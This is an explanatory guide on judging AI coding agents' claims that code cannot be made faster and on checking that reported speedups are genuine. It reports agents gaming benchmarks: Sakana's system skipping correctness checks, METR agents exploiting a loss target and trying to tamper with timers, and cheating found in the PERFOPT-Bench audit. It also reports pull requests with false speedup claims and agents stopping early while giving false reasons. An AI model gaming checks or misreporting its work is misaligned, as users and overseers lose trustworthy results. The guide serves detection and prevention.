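Even decades of failed attempts can't show by themselves whether a limit is real. The record of 49 multiplications for 4-by-4 complex matrices stood for more than fifty years before AlphaEvolve broke it. Sorting networks sort by a fixed sequence of compare-and-swap steps. The best known networks for 11 and 12 inputs date from 1969, but in *Proving 50-Year-Old Sorting Networks Optimal*, jix (2021) announced a proof that they can't be improved.

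### Test the agent on known cases

Someone who often receives such claims can measure how far to trust them by testing the agent on some tasks with a known optimum and others with a known faster program that the agent can't see. A false ceiling is a claim that a program can't be made faster when it can. A missed ceiling is a failure to recognise that a program is already optimal, for example by continuing to search until the budget runs out. The two errors should be counted separately, because a single accuracy figure doesn't show which one the agent makes. An agent that always claims a limit would have no missed ceilings, however many false ones it reported.

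Small sorting problems can supply known optima. Besides the four-number programs, there is a proof that a sorting network for nine inputs needs 25 comparisons. *Optimizing a Certified Proof Checker for a Large-Scale Computer-Generated Proof* (Cruz-Filipe and Schneider-Kamp, 2015) reports that this proof took more than a decade of processor time. The prompt must ask for the fewest comparisons or instructions, whichever the proof covers, rather than the shortest running time. A model may also remember famous results from its training data, so a safer source is an invented machine with a few unusual instructions, on which exhaustive search can find the optimum for short programs.

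To create tasks where the code is known to have room for improvement, the tester can slow down good code on purpose, as Cui and colleagues did, or use older versions of software that experts later made faster. Planted inefficiencies may be easier to spot than the ones agents usually miss. A harder test gives the agent code that another agent had stopped improving but that a later attempt made much faster.

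The two kinds of task should look alike, and the agent should get the same instructions and budget for both. Someone then has to read each closing message and record whether the agent claimed that the code could not be made faster.

The error rates alone don't show how often a claim is right, because that also depends on how common real limits are. In the following example, all three inputs are invented. Suppose that the program really is at its limit in 20% of cases. The agent claims a limit in 90% of those cases and in 40% of the rest. Out of 1,000 cases:

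| | Agent claims a limit | Agent makes no such claim | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program is at its limit | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| A faster program exists | 320 | 480 | 800 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

The agent claims a limit 500 times and is right 180 times, or 36%. It recognises nine out of ten real limits, but most of its claims are false because programs that can be made faster are four times as common as programs that can't. The agent is more reliable when it doesn't claim a limit, since a faster program exists in 96% of those cases.

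If real limits made up 60% of cases instead of 20%, the same agent's claims would be right 77% of the time. The claims should therefore be trusted less for untuned business software than for kernels that experts have already tuned. Users could estimate the share of real limits in their own work by picking some finished projects at random and searching hard for a faster program for each one. The estimate will be too high if the search misses faster programs that exist.

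A small test leaves a lot of uncertainty. If an agent makes no false claims on 30 tasks with headroom, its actual rate of false claims on such tasks could still be as high as 10%, by the same formula as for failed attempts. In the example, a 10% rate would add 80 false claims to the 180 true ones, so only 69% of the agent's claims would be true.

Further attempts can make up for an unreliable agent. Suppose a second model searches for a faster program after every claim, and finds one in 70% of the cases where it exists. Of the 320 false claims, 96 would remain, so 180 of the 276 remaining claims, or 65%, would be correct. An equally good third search would raise this share to 86% if its failures were independent of the second model's, and by less if both searches miss the same programs.

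## Checking that a faster result is genuine

A faster program disproves a claimed limit only if it does the same task under the same rules. Speed is easy to measure incorrectly, and an agent under pressure to reach a target may find a way to improve the score without making the code faster.

Sakana AI, a Japanese company, ran into this problem in public. On 20 February 2025, Lange, Prasad and colleagues (2025) presented a system that writes kernels for NVIDIA's GPUs in *The AI CUDA Engineer*. They reported that its kernels at least matched PyTorch on 186 of 250 KernelBench tasks, with a median speedup of 1.52× on those tasks and 50× or more on some. They also released the kernels, and one user who tested them measured a threefold slowdown instead of a speedup, according to Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model training*.

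*Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) quotes a correction that Sakana had issued by 24 February. The system had exploited a memory flaw in the evaluation code, which let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases. A kernel that avoids this check can score well without doing the calculation. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 401*, credits the discovery of the exploit to a Twitter user who had examined some of the kernels.

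### How often claimed speedups hold up

Two recent studies examined agents' pull requests, which are proposed changes that a project's maintainers merge or reject. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Merged, Not Measured*, collected 1,262 fixes for slow code that six coding agents had proposed to public projects up to October 2025. They then re-ran two small samples.

| Fixes that ran | Held up | Gained less than claimed | Did not hold up |
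|---|---|---|---|
| 23 rejected fixes that reported a measurement | 6 | 4 | 13 |
| 30 merged fixes that changed a test | 18 | 3 | 9 |

Of the 13 rejected fixes that did not hold up, six made the program slower and five made no measurable difference. One crashed, and one did not contain the change it described. The median speedup over all 23 was 1.02×.

The two rows are not comparable, because Qi and colleagues judged rejected and merged fixes by different standards. A rejected fix held up if it achieved at least half the claimed gain over three runs. A merged fix had to make the code at least 5% faster over 12 runs and also reach the claimed figure, if it had one. Only ten merged fixes had a claimed figure, and four of them reached it.

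Neither row gives a general failure rate. For 16 of the rejected fixes, the AI agent doing the re-runs had to make up a workload, which may not have been the one the fix targeted. The merged sample favoured small fixes, whose gains disappear easily.

The second study, *How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation?* (Peng, Calvo and colleagues, 2026), examined the evidence given with 1,130 pull requests by agents and 1,130 by people, up to June 2026. About 82% of the agents' requests and 81% of the people's reported some kind of validation. Where the type of evidence was clear, agents relied mainly on reasoning about the code in 51.4% of requests and on benchmarks in 46.1%. For people, the figures were 39.3% and 57.2%. About half of the validated requests in each group gave no performance figure.

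The share of agents' validated requests that relied on benchmarks rose from 31.6% in the second quarter of 2025 to 60.1% a year later, slightly above the 58.7% for people. But Peng and colleagues did not re-run anything, and they warn that agents may have learned to write plausible benchmark reports without measuring any better. A reported measurement is weak evidence on its own. All 23 rejected fixes in the first study came with one, and only six held up.

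### Wrong answers and lost precision

A program that passes the existing tests may still give wrong answers on other inputs. Qi and colleagues generated new tests for the changed lines in the 30 merged fixes and ran them on the old and new versions. The outputs differed in 24 cases. The difference was intended or harmless in 10 of these, but in the other 14 the fix changed the program's behaviour in a way its description did not mention.

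One fix replaced a simple scan with a binary search, which finds an item by repeatedly halving a sorted list. The new search missed an item that had been added in descending order. Another fix caused a rate limiter, which blocks clients that send too many requests, to let a blocked client through when there were more than 1,024 active clients. A third fix made a program crash on the 32nd type of component.

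Random tests can easily miss errors like these. If a program is wrong on one input in a thousand, 100 random tests find the error with a probability of only

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 10%,

and it takes about 3,000 tests to reach 95%. It is more efficient to aim at likely trouble spots: empty inputs, duplicates, data in ascending and descending order, and sizes just below and above any fixed number in the new code, such as 32 or 1,024. The old program supplies the right answers, as long as it was correct.

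Lower precision is a less visible kind of wrong answer. One merged fix calculated covariance, a measure of how two quantities vary together, with a faster formula that reads the data only once. The error reached 13% on data far from zero. The simpler case of variance shows why. The one-pass formula takes the average of the squares and subtracts the square of the average. For the numbers 1,000,001, 1,000,002 and 1,000,003, that is

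1,000,004,000,004.67 − 1,000,004,000,004 = 0.67.

A program that keeps only seven digits can't tell the two large numbers apart, so it loses the answer completely. The same program would be accurate on the numbers 1, 2 and 3, so a test with small numbers would not reveal the problem.

An engineer can check precision by comparing the output with that of a slow, high-precision calculation, using data that includes large offsets and a mix of very large and very small values. The user should set the permitted error before the search begins. Otherwise it is tempting to accept whatever error the fastest program has.

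Some faulty programs also give different answers on different runs. Wafer, a company that tests AI-written GPU kernels, describes one that used more fast memory than it was allowed and read whatever was stored beyond that limit. A test that tolerates small errors may accept such a kernel. Wafer compares the outputs of repeated runs bit for bit, and clears cached memory between timings so that leftover data is less likely to hide the fault. A mismatch is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove there is an error, because a parallel program may add numbers in a different order each time, which can change the last digits.

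### Stored results, postponed work and faulty timing

A program can store its answers and return them when the same request comes again. If the benchmark repeats one input, only the first run calculates the answer. Suppose a calculation takes 10 milliseconds and a lookup takes almost no time. Over 100 runs on the same input, the average is 0.1 milliseconds, an apparent speedup of 100×. If only 20% of requests in real use are repeats, the average is 8 milliseconds and the speedup is 1.25×.

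To check whether a speedup comes from stored answers, testers can use new data of the same size for every timed run, or repeat inputs as often as real users do. They can also change the underlying data between two identical requests to see whether the program returns an outdated answer. Stored answers also take up memory, which people and agents rarely mention. Peng and colleagues found 96 pull requests that reported a speed gain from caching or buffering, and only 17 also reported that memory use got worse.

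Other programs do the work after the timer has stopped. In one case from Qi and colleagues, GitHub's Copilot agent cut the time to load a module from about 170 milliseconds to 13 by postponing some imports until the first command. The maintainer rejected the change because every session includes that command, so users would have waited just as long. Another fix delayed screen updates to combine them. This cut the number of updates by 75% when they came in bursts, but froze the display for four seconds when they came steadily.

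To catch postponed work, the timer should run from when the input is available until the result is ready to use, including any preparation the program needs each time. For GPU code, the timer should stop only after the GPU has finished, because the main program normally continues as soon as it has launched a kernel. A timer stopped at that point measures only the launch.

Sometimes the two versions being compared are the same. One agent's before-and-after profile of an add-on for Blender, a 3D graphics program, used the same version of the code both times. When Qi and colleagues compared the real versions, the new one was 57 times slower on one benchmark. In another project, the change the agent described was missing from the code, and the old and new builds were identical. Before timing anything, an engineer should confirm that the two builds differ and that the changed code actually runs.

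The two versions should then run alternately on the same machine, enough times to separate a gain from noise, and on inputs of several sizes. The binary search that missed an item was 9% slower than the old scan on the four items in the agent's own test, but 4.8 times faster on 600 items.

A performance test can protect a speedup from later changes, but only if the old code fails it. For 28 of the merged fixes, the accompanying tests could run on the old code, and for 17 of those the old code passed. One rejected fix came with a test that allowed 100 milliseconds for a job the old code did in about 41 microseconds, so the program could have become 2,000 times slower and still passed.

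### Tuning to the benchmark

A program can give correct answers and be timed fairly, yet be fast only on the benchmark's own data. This distorted results in the PERFOPT-Bench study (July 2026), where some of the speedups Cui and colleagues first measured were far larger than ordinary optimisation could explain. The largest was 492.8×, whereas the best verified speedup in the study was 23.5×.

Each submission had to pass hidden correctness tests. An automated screen then flagged suspicious results, and for each flagged result a performance expert examined the code, the timing logs and the record of the agent's work. The audit found shortcuts in seven of the 84 combinations of task, model and harness. In four, the program produced the expected answers without doing the intended work. Two others bypassed part of the required behaviour, and one swapped a file produced by the build. Six came from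 GPT-5.5 and one from Kimi K2.6. There may have been more, because the expert reviewed only the flagged results.

Cui and colleagues discarded these results and reran the tasks with stricter instructions. Six of the seven pairings then had a valid result, between 1.0× and 13.1×. On one task, a solver for equations whose coefficients are mostly zero, GPT-5.5 in Codex and Kimi K2.6 in OpenCode had used the same kind of shortcut. Under the stricter instructions, GPT-5.5 made the solver 13.1 times faster, while Kimi K2.6 made it very slightly slower. A disqualified speedup therefore doesn't show whether the code can genuinely be made faster.

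The study does not give a ranking from before the audit, so it is unknown how much the order changed. A single shortcut could have changed it a lot. If a combination's true result on one task is 10× and a shortcut raises it to 490×, its geometric mean over 12 tasks rises by a factor of

49^(1/12) ≈ 1.38.

That would have lifted the combination with the fourth-highest mean, 7.4×, above the highest, 9.9×.

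Cui and colleagues also wrote instructions for an independent AI reviewer. It looks for changes to the tests or timing code, stored answers, a reduced workload, failures on inputs outside the public examples, and reliance on leftover files or other hidden state. The most direct check is to replace the benchmark's data with equivalent data. If most of the speedup disappears, the program was tuned to the original data.

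Tuning a program to its real workload is good engineering, so the replacement data should resemble what the program will handle in use. Luu's *There's no reason for software to be slow anymore* describes an experiment with ripgrep, a tool that searches files for text patterns. An agent added a compiler that turns a search pattern into machine code while the normal search is already running. The test queries came from the history of Luu's coding agent. A few very simple queries ran 2 to 4 times faster, but the gain was about 7% on representative queries held out from the tuning. An overall gain of that size would be expected if queries that took a tenth of the search time became three times faster and the rest stayed the same.

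Luu calls the write-up quick and non-rigorous, so the exact figures deserve little weight. But the compiler came from a project that had the same problem on a larger scale. An agent with access to a public benchmark had spent a month speeding up a pattern-matching engine. The engine was more than ten times slower than the best engines on benchmarks the agent had not seen. After Luu told the agent that a held-out benchmark existed and that the engine was doing poorly on it, the agent improved the engine to roughly the level of second-tier engines.

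Held-out data becomes less useful as a check if the agent keeps receiving results from it, because the agent can then tune the program to that data as well. The final measurement should use data that was not used in the search. For a tool in daily use, the next week's real requests are a good source.

### Results below the lower bound

A lower bound on running time shows how much faster a program might still become, and it can also expose errors. If a program appears to run faster than the bound allows, the measurement, the program or the bound is wrong.

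Take the earlier task of adding two lists of a billion 16-bit numbers on an H100, which needs at least 1.8 milliseconds. Suppose an agent reports 0.9 milliseconds. Moving the necessary 6 gigabytes in that time requires about 6.7 terabytes per second, twice what the chip's memory can deliver. The cause can be found in three steps:

1. **Test the measurement.** Time the program again with fresh data, and wait for the GPU to finish. Then double the length of the lists. The time should roughly double as well. If it hardly changes, the timer is missing the work or the program is skipping it.
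2. **Test the program.** Change one number at a random position and see whether the corresponding sum changes correctly. If the program ignores half of the data, each such test has a 50% chance of revealing it, and ten tests miss the fault only about once in a thousand times.
3. **Test the bound.** If the time and the answers are right, use a profiler to see how much data came from main memory. If it was much less than 6 gigabytes, the bound counted traffic that the program could avoid, for example because some data was already in a cache. If it was the full 6 gigabytes, the memory must be faster than the bound assumed.

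The third step matters because an honest program can beat a bad bound. One of the operations for which Lange and colleagues reported a speedup of 50× or more was multiplication by a diagonal matrix, which contains only zeros outside its diagonal. A speedup that large is possible. With 4,096 rows and columns and ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, a full matrix product takes at least 2.05 milliseconds on an H100. But multiplying by a diagonal matrix only requires scaling each row of the other matrix by one number. The program reads one full matrix and writes another:

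2 × 4,096² × 4 bytes ≈ 134 megabytes
134 megabytes ÷ 3.35 terabytes per second ≈ 0.04 ms

That is about 51 times less than 2.05 milliseconds. Someone who calculated the bound for a full product would wrongly suspect that the faster result is not genuine, because most of the work counted in that bound is multiplication by zero.

A false result can also be slower than the bound. Huang and colleagues found that, for fused kernels, ordinary PyTorch programs take about 22 times the bound on average. In such a case, a program could skip most of its work, appear ten times faster than the PyTorch program and still take about twice as long as the bound. Only the checks on its answers and timing would expose it.

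## Keeping an agent at work, and deciding when to stop

A user can reduce premature stopping by changing the agent's instructions or by letting the harness decide when a run ends. The effects of two methods have been measured on optimisation tasks: returning test results and profiles when the agent tries to stop, as PerfAgent does, and keeping summaries of earlier attempts. The evidence for the other methods comes mostly from people who use them.

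Every run still has to end, and it often makes sense to stop while the program could still be made faster, because the remaining speedup would take more work than it is worth.

### Giving the agent a number to beat

Woolf (2026), in *Writing Rust code that's faster than state-of-the-art libraries*, publishes the prompts he used to get Claude Opus 4.5 to speed up machine learning code. In the first, he told the agent to continue until the benchmarks stopped improving and the code was "as fast as it can be". Opus 4.5 adjusted a few settings, which made the code only a little faster, and then stopped.

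The second prompt told the agent to time the unchanged code first, then make every benchmark run at least 1.2 times faster than that baseline, "ideally as fast as possible". It also banned tampering with the benchmarks and asked for results compared with the baseline after each round. Woolf reports that the agent kept going after it passed the 1.2× target and stopped only if a target was infeasible. A judgement that a target is infeasible needs the same checks as any other claimed limit.

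Both prompts told the agent to continue until it ran out of ideas, so that instruction can't explain the difference. A target gives the agent a test that a 1.1× speedup fails. But the second prompt also added the baseline and the regular reports, and this is one person's experience, not a controlled comparison. When Anthropic's engineers sped up claude.ai, Claude also worked best with a number to beat, according to Help Net Security. That team's targets turned out to be too modest, so a target works better as a minimum than as a stopping point.

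In a later version of the prompt, which he posted on Hacker News as minimaxir, Woolf warns the agent that the problem is very difficult and that traditional approaches "WILL fail", and he encourages radical low-level changes and new algorithms. He says this paragraph brought further speedups in projects he thought had already converged. But the warning presents a guess as a fact. A user who has a list of failed approaches can give the agent that list instead.

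The later prompt also lets the agent give up as much as 5% of a quality measure such as accuracy. Each session measures a new baseline, so the losses can build up if the user runs the prompt repeatedly. After five sessions, the program could retain only

0.95⁵ ≈ 77%

of its original accuracy, although every session stayed within the rules. Comparing each version with the original program prevents this.

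### Taking the decision away from the agent

Claude Code's /goal command lets the user set a finish condition. Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal* explains that a small, fast model checks the condition after every turn. If the condition doesn't hold, the agent starts another turn. The goal clears when the condition holds, when the checking model judges it impossible, or when an error occurs that the user has to fix.

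The impossibility rule is a weak point for optimisation. According to the third-party guide Loop Engineering, the checking model sees only what the agent has put into the conversation. If the agent writes that memory is saturated and nothing faster is possible, the checking model may accept the claim even if it is false, and clear the goal. The claim would then look independently confirmed.

A stop hook can avoid this. Anthropic describes it as a setting that applies to every session in its scope and can run a script, so it can build, test and time the program without relying on the agent's report. A suitable condition might be that all tests pass and the median time is below 40 milliseconds. Loop Engineering also recommends adding a maximum number of turns to a /goal condition.

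Nuko Nova Dynamics' *How it works* describes one such hook. After each turn, a script looks up the session's goal, counts the tokens used, and checks limits on budget, time and the number of continuations. If the run is within these limits, the script keeps the agent from stopping and returns a message, which Claude Code passes to the model. A separate evaluator can judge the result "complete", "incomplete" or "unverifiable". "Unverifiable" suits cases where the agent claims a hardware limit without a calculation.

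These pages explain how the tools work but give no measurements of how much they help. The feedback the harness gives the agent probably matters a great deal. PerfAgent's timings and profiles helped a lot, whereas the encouraging messages in Anthropic's V8 test barely changed the scores.

### Loops and logs

The software company Verdent quotes the instructions for autoresearch, Karpathy's one-file loop. The agent must not ask whether it has reached a good stopping point, because "the human might be asleep". It must also reject tiny gains that make the code much more complicated.

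Garry's List reproduces one of Karpathy's runs, which improved the training of a small language model. The agent ran 83 experiments and kept 15 changes, or 18%. At that success rate, strings of failures are normal. If every experiment had the same independent chance of success, a rule of stopping after ten failures in a row would end the run after about 35 experiments on average. In practice, that chance usually falls as the agent uses up the easy gains.

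An endless loop can also waste a lot of money. jeremytian, in *Can Claude Code in a loop improve a production enterprise AI agent*, compared three automatic methods of improving the precision, not the speed, of a company's AI agent. Precision rose from 0.734 to 0.818 with Claude Code in a loop, 0.843 with autoresearch and 0.877 with a system called AutoAgent. The comparison cost about $67,000, yet all three methods found their best solution very early. The team that ran it develops its own optimisation methods, and Claude Code started later than the others. When a loop stops making progress, a rule that forces a different kind of change, like the one HeyGen's engineers added, may help more than extra time.

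A log of earlier tests lets a new agent session continue the search without repeating them. Metaview's *Improving React page performance with AI agents* describes how Claude Opus 4.5 sped up a web page that stuttered on slow computers. The agent first built a tool that replayed a recorded session at three times normal speed on an artificially slowed processor. A shared file held the baseline, a list of ideas and the results so far. Each new agent session picked an idea from the file, tested it and added the result. The 95th-percentile frame time, which only the slowest 5% of frames exceed, fell by about 76%. Metaview reports no comparison without the file.

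Hari, Balaji and colleagues (2026) did make such a comparison in *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents*. Their system summarised the lessons of each round for later use. Removing the summaries clearly hurt GPT-5-mini when it wrote ordinary GPU code, but made little difference to the stronger GPT-5.2, or to GPT-5-mini when it wrote in a simplified language that the researchers had designed for the purpose.

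A log entry should record the experiment without drawing a final conclusion. An agent in the next session can work out what to skip and what to try from "Blocks of 64: 41.2 to 41.5 ms over 20 alternating runs, tests passed, not tried with the new data layout", but not from "The program is memory-bound and the project is complete".

### Targets that invite cheating

If a target is below the minimum possible running time, an agent can meet it only by cheating. Adding two long lists on an H100 had a lower bound of 1.8 milliseconds, so an agent told to reach 1 millisecond would have to skip some of the work or falsify the timing. Nobody appears to have measured whether agents cheat more often when a target is unreachable, but they do exploit the exact wording of targets.

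In a study by METR, agents tried to reduce the time needed to train a small language model to a fixed loss, a measure of its error. One trick was to train past the planned end and stop at the first check that reached the required loss. Another was to freeze part of the network once the loss came within about 0.001 of it. The maintainer of the public contest the task is based on would reject both as brittle. METR had already moved the timer and the loss calculation out of the agents' reach because agents had tried to cheat through them in earlier versions.

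Forbidding cheating in the prompt is not enough. Hari and colleagues repeated four GPT-5-mini experiments with an explicit ban. The number of attempts that a reviewing model flagged as cheating fell in two experiments and rose in the other two, and the total rose from 97 to 126. They also found that once an agent had cheated, its later attempts tended to contain the same trick. In a keep-or-revert loop, later changes build on any undetected cheat, so the checks have to run before the harness keeps a change. An earlier procedure of Woolf's, as rezhajul summarises it, ended by accusing the agent of cheating and then making it match the output of a trusted program, which is more useful than the accusation because anyone can verify the match.

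Before setting a target, the user can compare it with a lower bound. The user can also give the agent an acceptable way to miss the target. For example, the instructions could read: "If you cannot reach the target, submit the fastest correct version and report what you tried and what now limits it. That counts as a complete result." This also makes it easier for an agent that is inclined to stop to do so, so the harness should accept such a report only if it includes measurements and a list of failed experiments.

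### When more speed is not worth its price

A program reaches an economic ceiling when it could still become faster but the expected benefit is less than the cost of trying. Suppose that a program costs $50,000 a year to run. Each further attempt costs $40 and has a 5% chance of cutting the running cost by 1%. On average, an attempt saves

0.05 × 0.01 × $50,000 = $25 a year.

The agent should stop if the company will replace the program in a year. If the program will run for three more years, the average saving is $75 and the agent should continue. The code and the machine are the same in both cases, so an agent that stops because the program will soon be replaced should say that more work isn't worthwhile, not that the program can't be made faster.

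People may also be a cheaper way to get the next improvement. METR's July 2026 study proposes the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and human engineers would achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value below that budget, and people are better value above it.

METR estimated how much labor each 1% reduction in training time took in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality as fast as possible on eight H100s. Contestants cut the time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under 2 minutes by April 2026. Two of the most active contestants estimated that six of their records had taken 142 hours of work and saved 9.8% in total, or about 14 hours for each 1%. METR combined this with a language model's estimates for the other records and arrived at about 16 hours per 1%, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

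Most of those hours went into ideas that failed. For one record, a contestant spent about three days trying roughly 30 ideas, and the one that worked saved 3.1%. An agent that gave up after ten failures might have missed that idea.

METR then ran six models, starting from a record of 85.56 seconds set in March 2026 and spending up to $10,000 on a run. The harness pushed the agents to continue because they often declared the work complete without trying very hard. Repeated timings showed that the apparent progress by GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 was noise. Claude Opus 4.8 cut the time by about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 by about 1%. The horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300, with Opus 4.8 the highest.

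Even under pressure to continue, the agents tried few ambitious changes. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 versions, mostly with different values for the same few settings. The contest's maintainer would accept changes that accounted for about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and half of GPT-5.5's.

The estimates depend heavily on the assumed cost of human work:

| Human cost of a 1% gain | Horizon for Opus 4.8 | Horizon for GPT-5.5 |
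|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

METR's harness was also inefficient, with experiments making up 70–90% of the cost of most runs. The starting code already contained improvements made by agents, which left fewer for the tested agents to find. The study covers a single, heavily tuned program and doesn't measure people and agents working together. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* calls the first results underwhelming, but notes that the newest models could do better.

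The best time to switch from an agent to people is before the horizon. Suppose an agent saves 1% for the first $500 and another 0.32% for the next $2,800. People would also save 1.32% for the same total of $3,300, so the agent's horizon is $3,300. But people could have saved the last 0.32% for $800. The user should therefore switch after $500, which costs $2,000 less than using people from the start.

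### Using the calculated limit to guide and end runs

Hari and colleagues used lower bounds to decide both what an agent should try and when it should stop. They tested three models on 59 KernelBench problems, with 40 attempts at each. For every problem, they divided the best time so far by the calculated limit to get the gap, then ranked the agent's ideas by

priority = (expected speedup)^(1 + max(0, log₁₀(gap ÷ 5))) ÷ risk,

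where the risk combines the chance that the idea is hard to implement with the chance that it doesn't help. Suppose a safe idea promises 1.2× with a risk score of 1, and a bold one promises 3× with a score of 3. With a gap of 5, the exponent is 1 and the safe idea wins by 1.2 to 1. With a gap of 50, the exponent is 2 and the bold idea wins by 3 to 1.44. The agent therefore attempts a redesign when the kernel is far from the limit and makes small adjustments when it is close.

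When the models wrote in the simplified language, this guidance raised the average speedup over PyTorch from 1.27× to 1.56× for GPT-5-mini and from 1.69× to 2.07× for GPT-5. GPT-5.2 did slightly worse with it, at 2.79× instead of 2.85×. The guidance also included planning steps and summaries, so the gains can't be attributed to the calculated limit alone.

To test stopping rules, Hari and colleagues replayed finished runs and worked out what each rule would have saved and lost. A rule could end work on a problem only once the kernel was faster than PyTorch. The table shows results for GPT-5.2 with the guidance and the simplified language.

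| Stop when the time is | Tokens saved | Average speedup kept |
|---|---|---|
| At most 1.25 times the limit | 15% | 99.6% |
| At most 2 times the limit | 20% | 97% |
| At most 4 times the limit | 42% | 90% |
| At most 2 times the limit, or after 16 attempts without progress | 36% | 94% |
| At most 2 times the limit, or after 4 attempts without progress | 61% | 85% |

Stopping after four failed attempts saved the most tokens but lost the most speedup. Across nine combinations of model and method, the best rule for each saved 19–43% of the tokens and kept at least 95% of the speedup. The researchers chose these rules after seeing the results, so the rules might do worse on new problems.

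A stop under these rules means only that more attempts by the same agent are unlikely to be worthwhile. The kernel may still be far from its limit. The best rule for GPT-5 ended work on kernels that still took up to 3.5 times the calculated minimum time. Taking the fastest valid kernel from any run gave an average speedup of 3.91×, compared with 2.85× for the best single method and a calculated limit of 7.46×.

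### Whether a tendency to stop makes agents safer

Greenblatt calls the drive to stop early misaligned because it overrides the user's instructions. Replies to his account argued that this particular drive makes people safer on balance, and that developers should not rush to train it out. One reply said that, all else being equal, something that gets tired is less dangerous than something that doesn't. Another saw the drive as a hopeful sign that training may tend to produce systems that settle for a good enough result rather than pursue a goal without limit.

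Greenblatt agreed that early stopping adds little risk by itself at present, but he did not agree that it makes anyone safer. He sees it as evidence that training rewards the wrong things, which could be a large risk elsewhere. He also thinks it probably does slightly more harm on tasks that are hard to check, and that it makes models look less capable than they are. He tentatively considers this slightly bad overall.

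The replies compare agents that differ only in persistence, but the agents Greenblatt describes also ignored explicit conditions and gave false reasons for stopping. An agent that stops early and says so would keep any safety benefit without misleading its user. Users can also limit an agent's time, spending and access directly, whatever the model is inclined to do.

### A closing report that others can check

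An agent's last message should give the reader enough information to challenge its decision to stop. The table shows such a message for an invented program that totals sales for each shop in a chain.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Type of claim | More work is not worth its cost. The program has not reached a proven limit. |
| Result | 62 ms, down from 900 ms (14.5×). Median of 50 runs, alternating with the old version. Both versions give identical totals on 30 days of data not used in the search. |
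| Lower bound | 40 ms. The program reads 500 million records of 16 bytes, or 8 GB, and the memory delivers at most 200 GB per second. |
| Assumptions | The record format stays the same. Every run reads all records and reuses no earlier totals. |
| Measured gap | 22 ms, so at most a further 1.55× under these assumptions. The program reads 129 GB per second, 65% of the peak. |
| Attempts | 31 experiments, 11 kept. A fresh session ran 8 of them and a different model ran 7. The last 9 showed no gain above the noise of 0.5%. |
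| Remaining ideas | Larger memory pages might save 5 ms and would cost about $60 to test. Records of 6 bytes would lower the bound to 15 ms, but another team would have to change its software, at a cost of about $3,600. |
| Value of more speed | Nobody waits for the result. At 20,000 runs a day and $2 per server-hour, reaching the 40 ms bound would save about $90 a year. Smaller records would save at most $190. |
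| When to reconsider | The number of runs grows about twentyfold, or the other team changes the record format anyway. |

The harness should fill in the times, the test results and the number of experiments from its own records, because the agent may get them wrong or overstate them. Human review matters most for the assumptions. Someone who knows that the other team plans to change the record format next month can reopen the work without reading any code.
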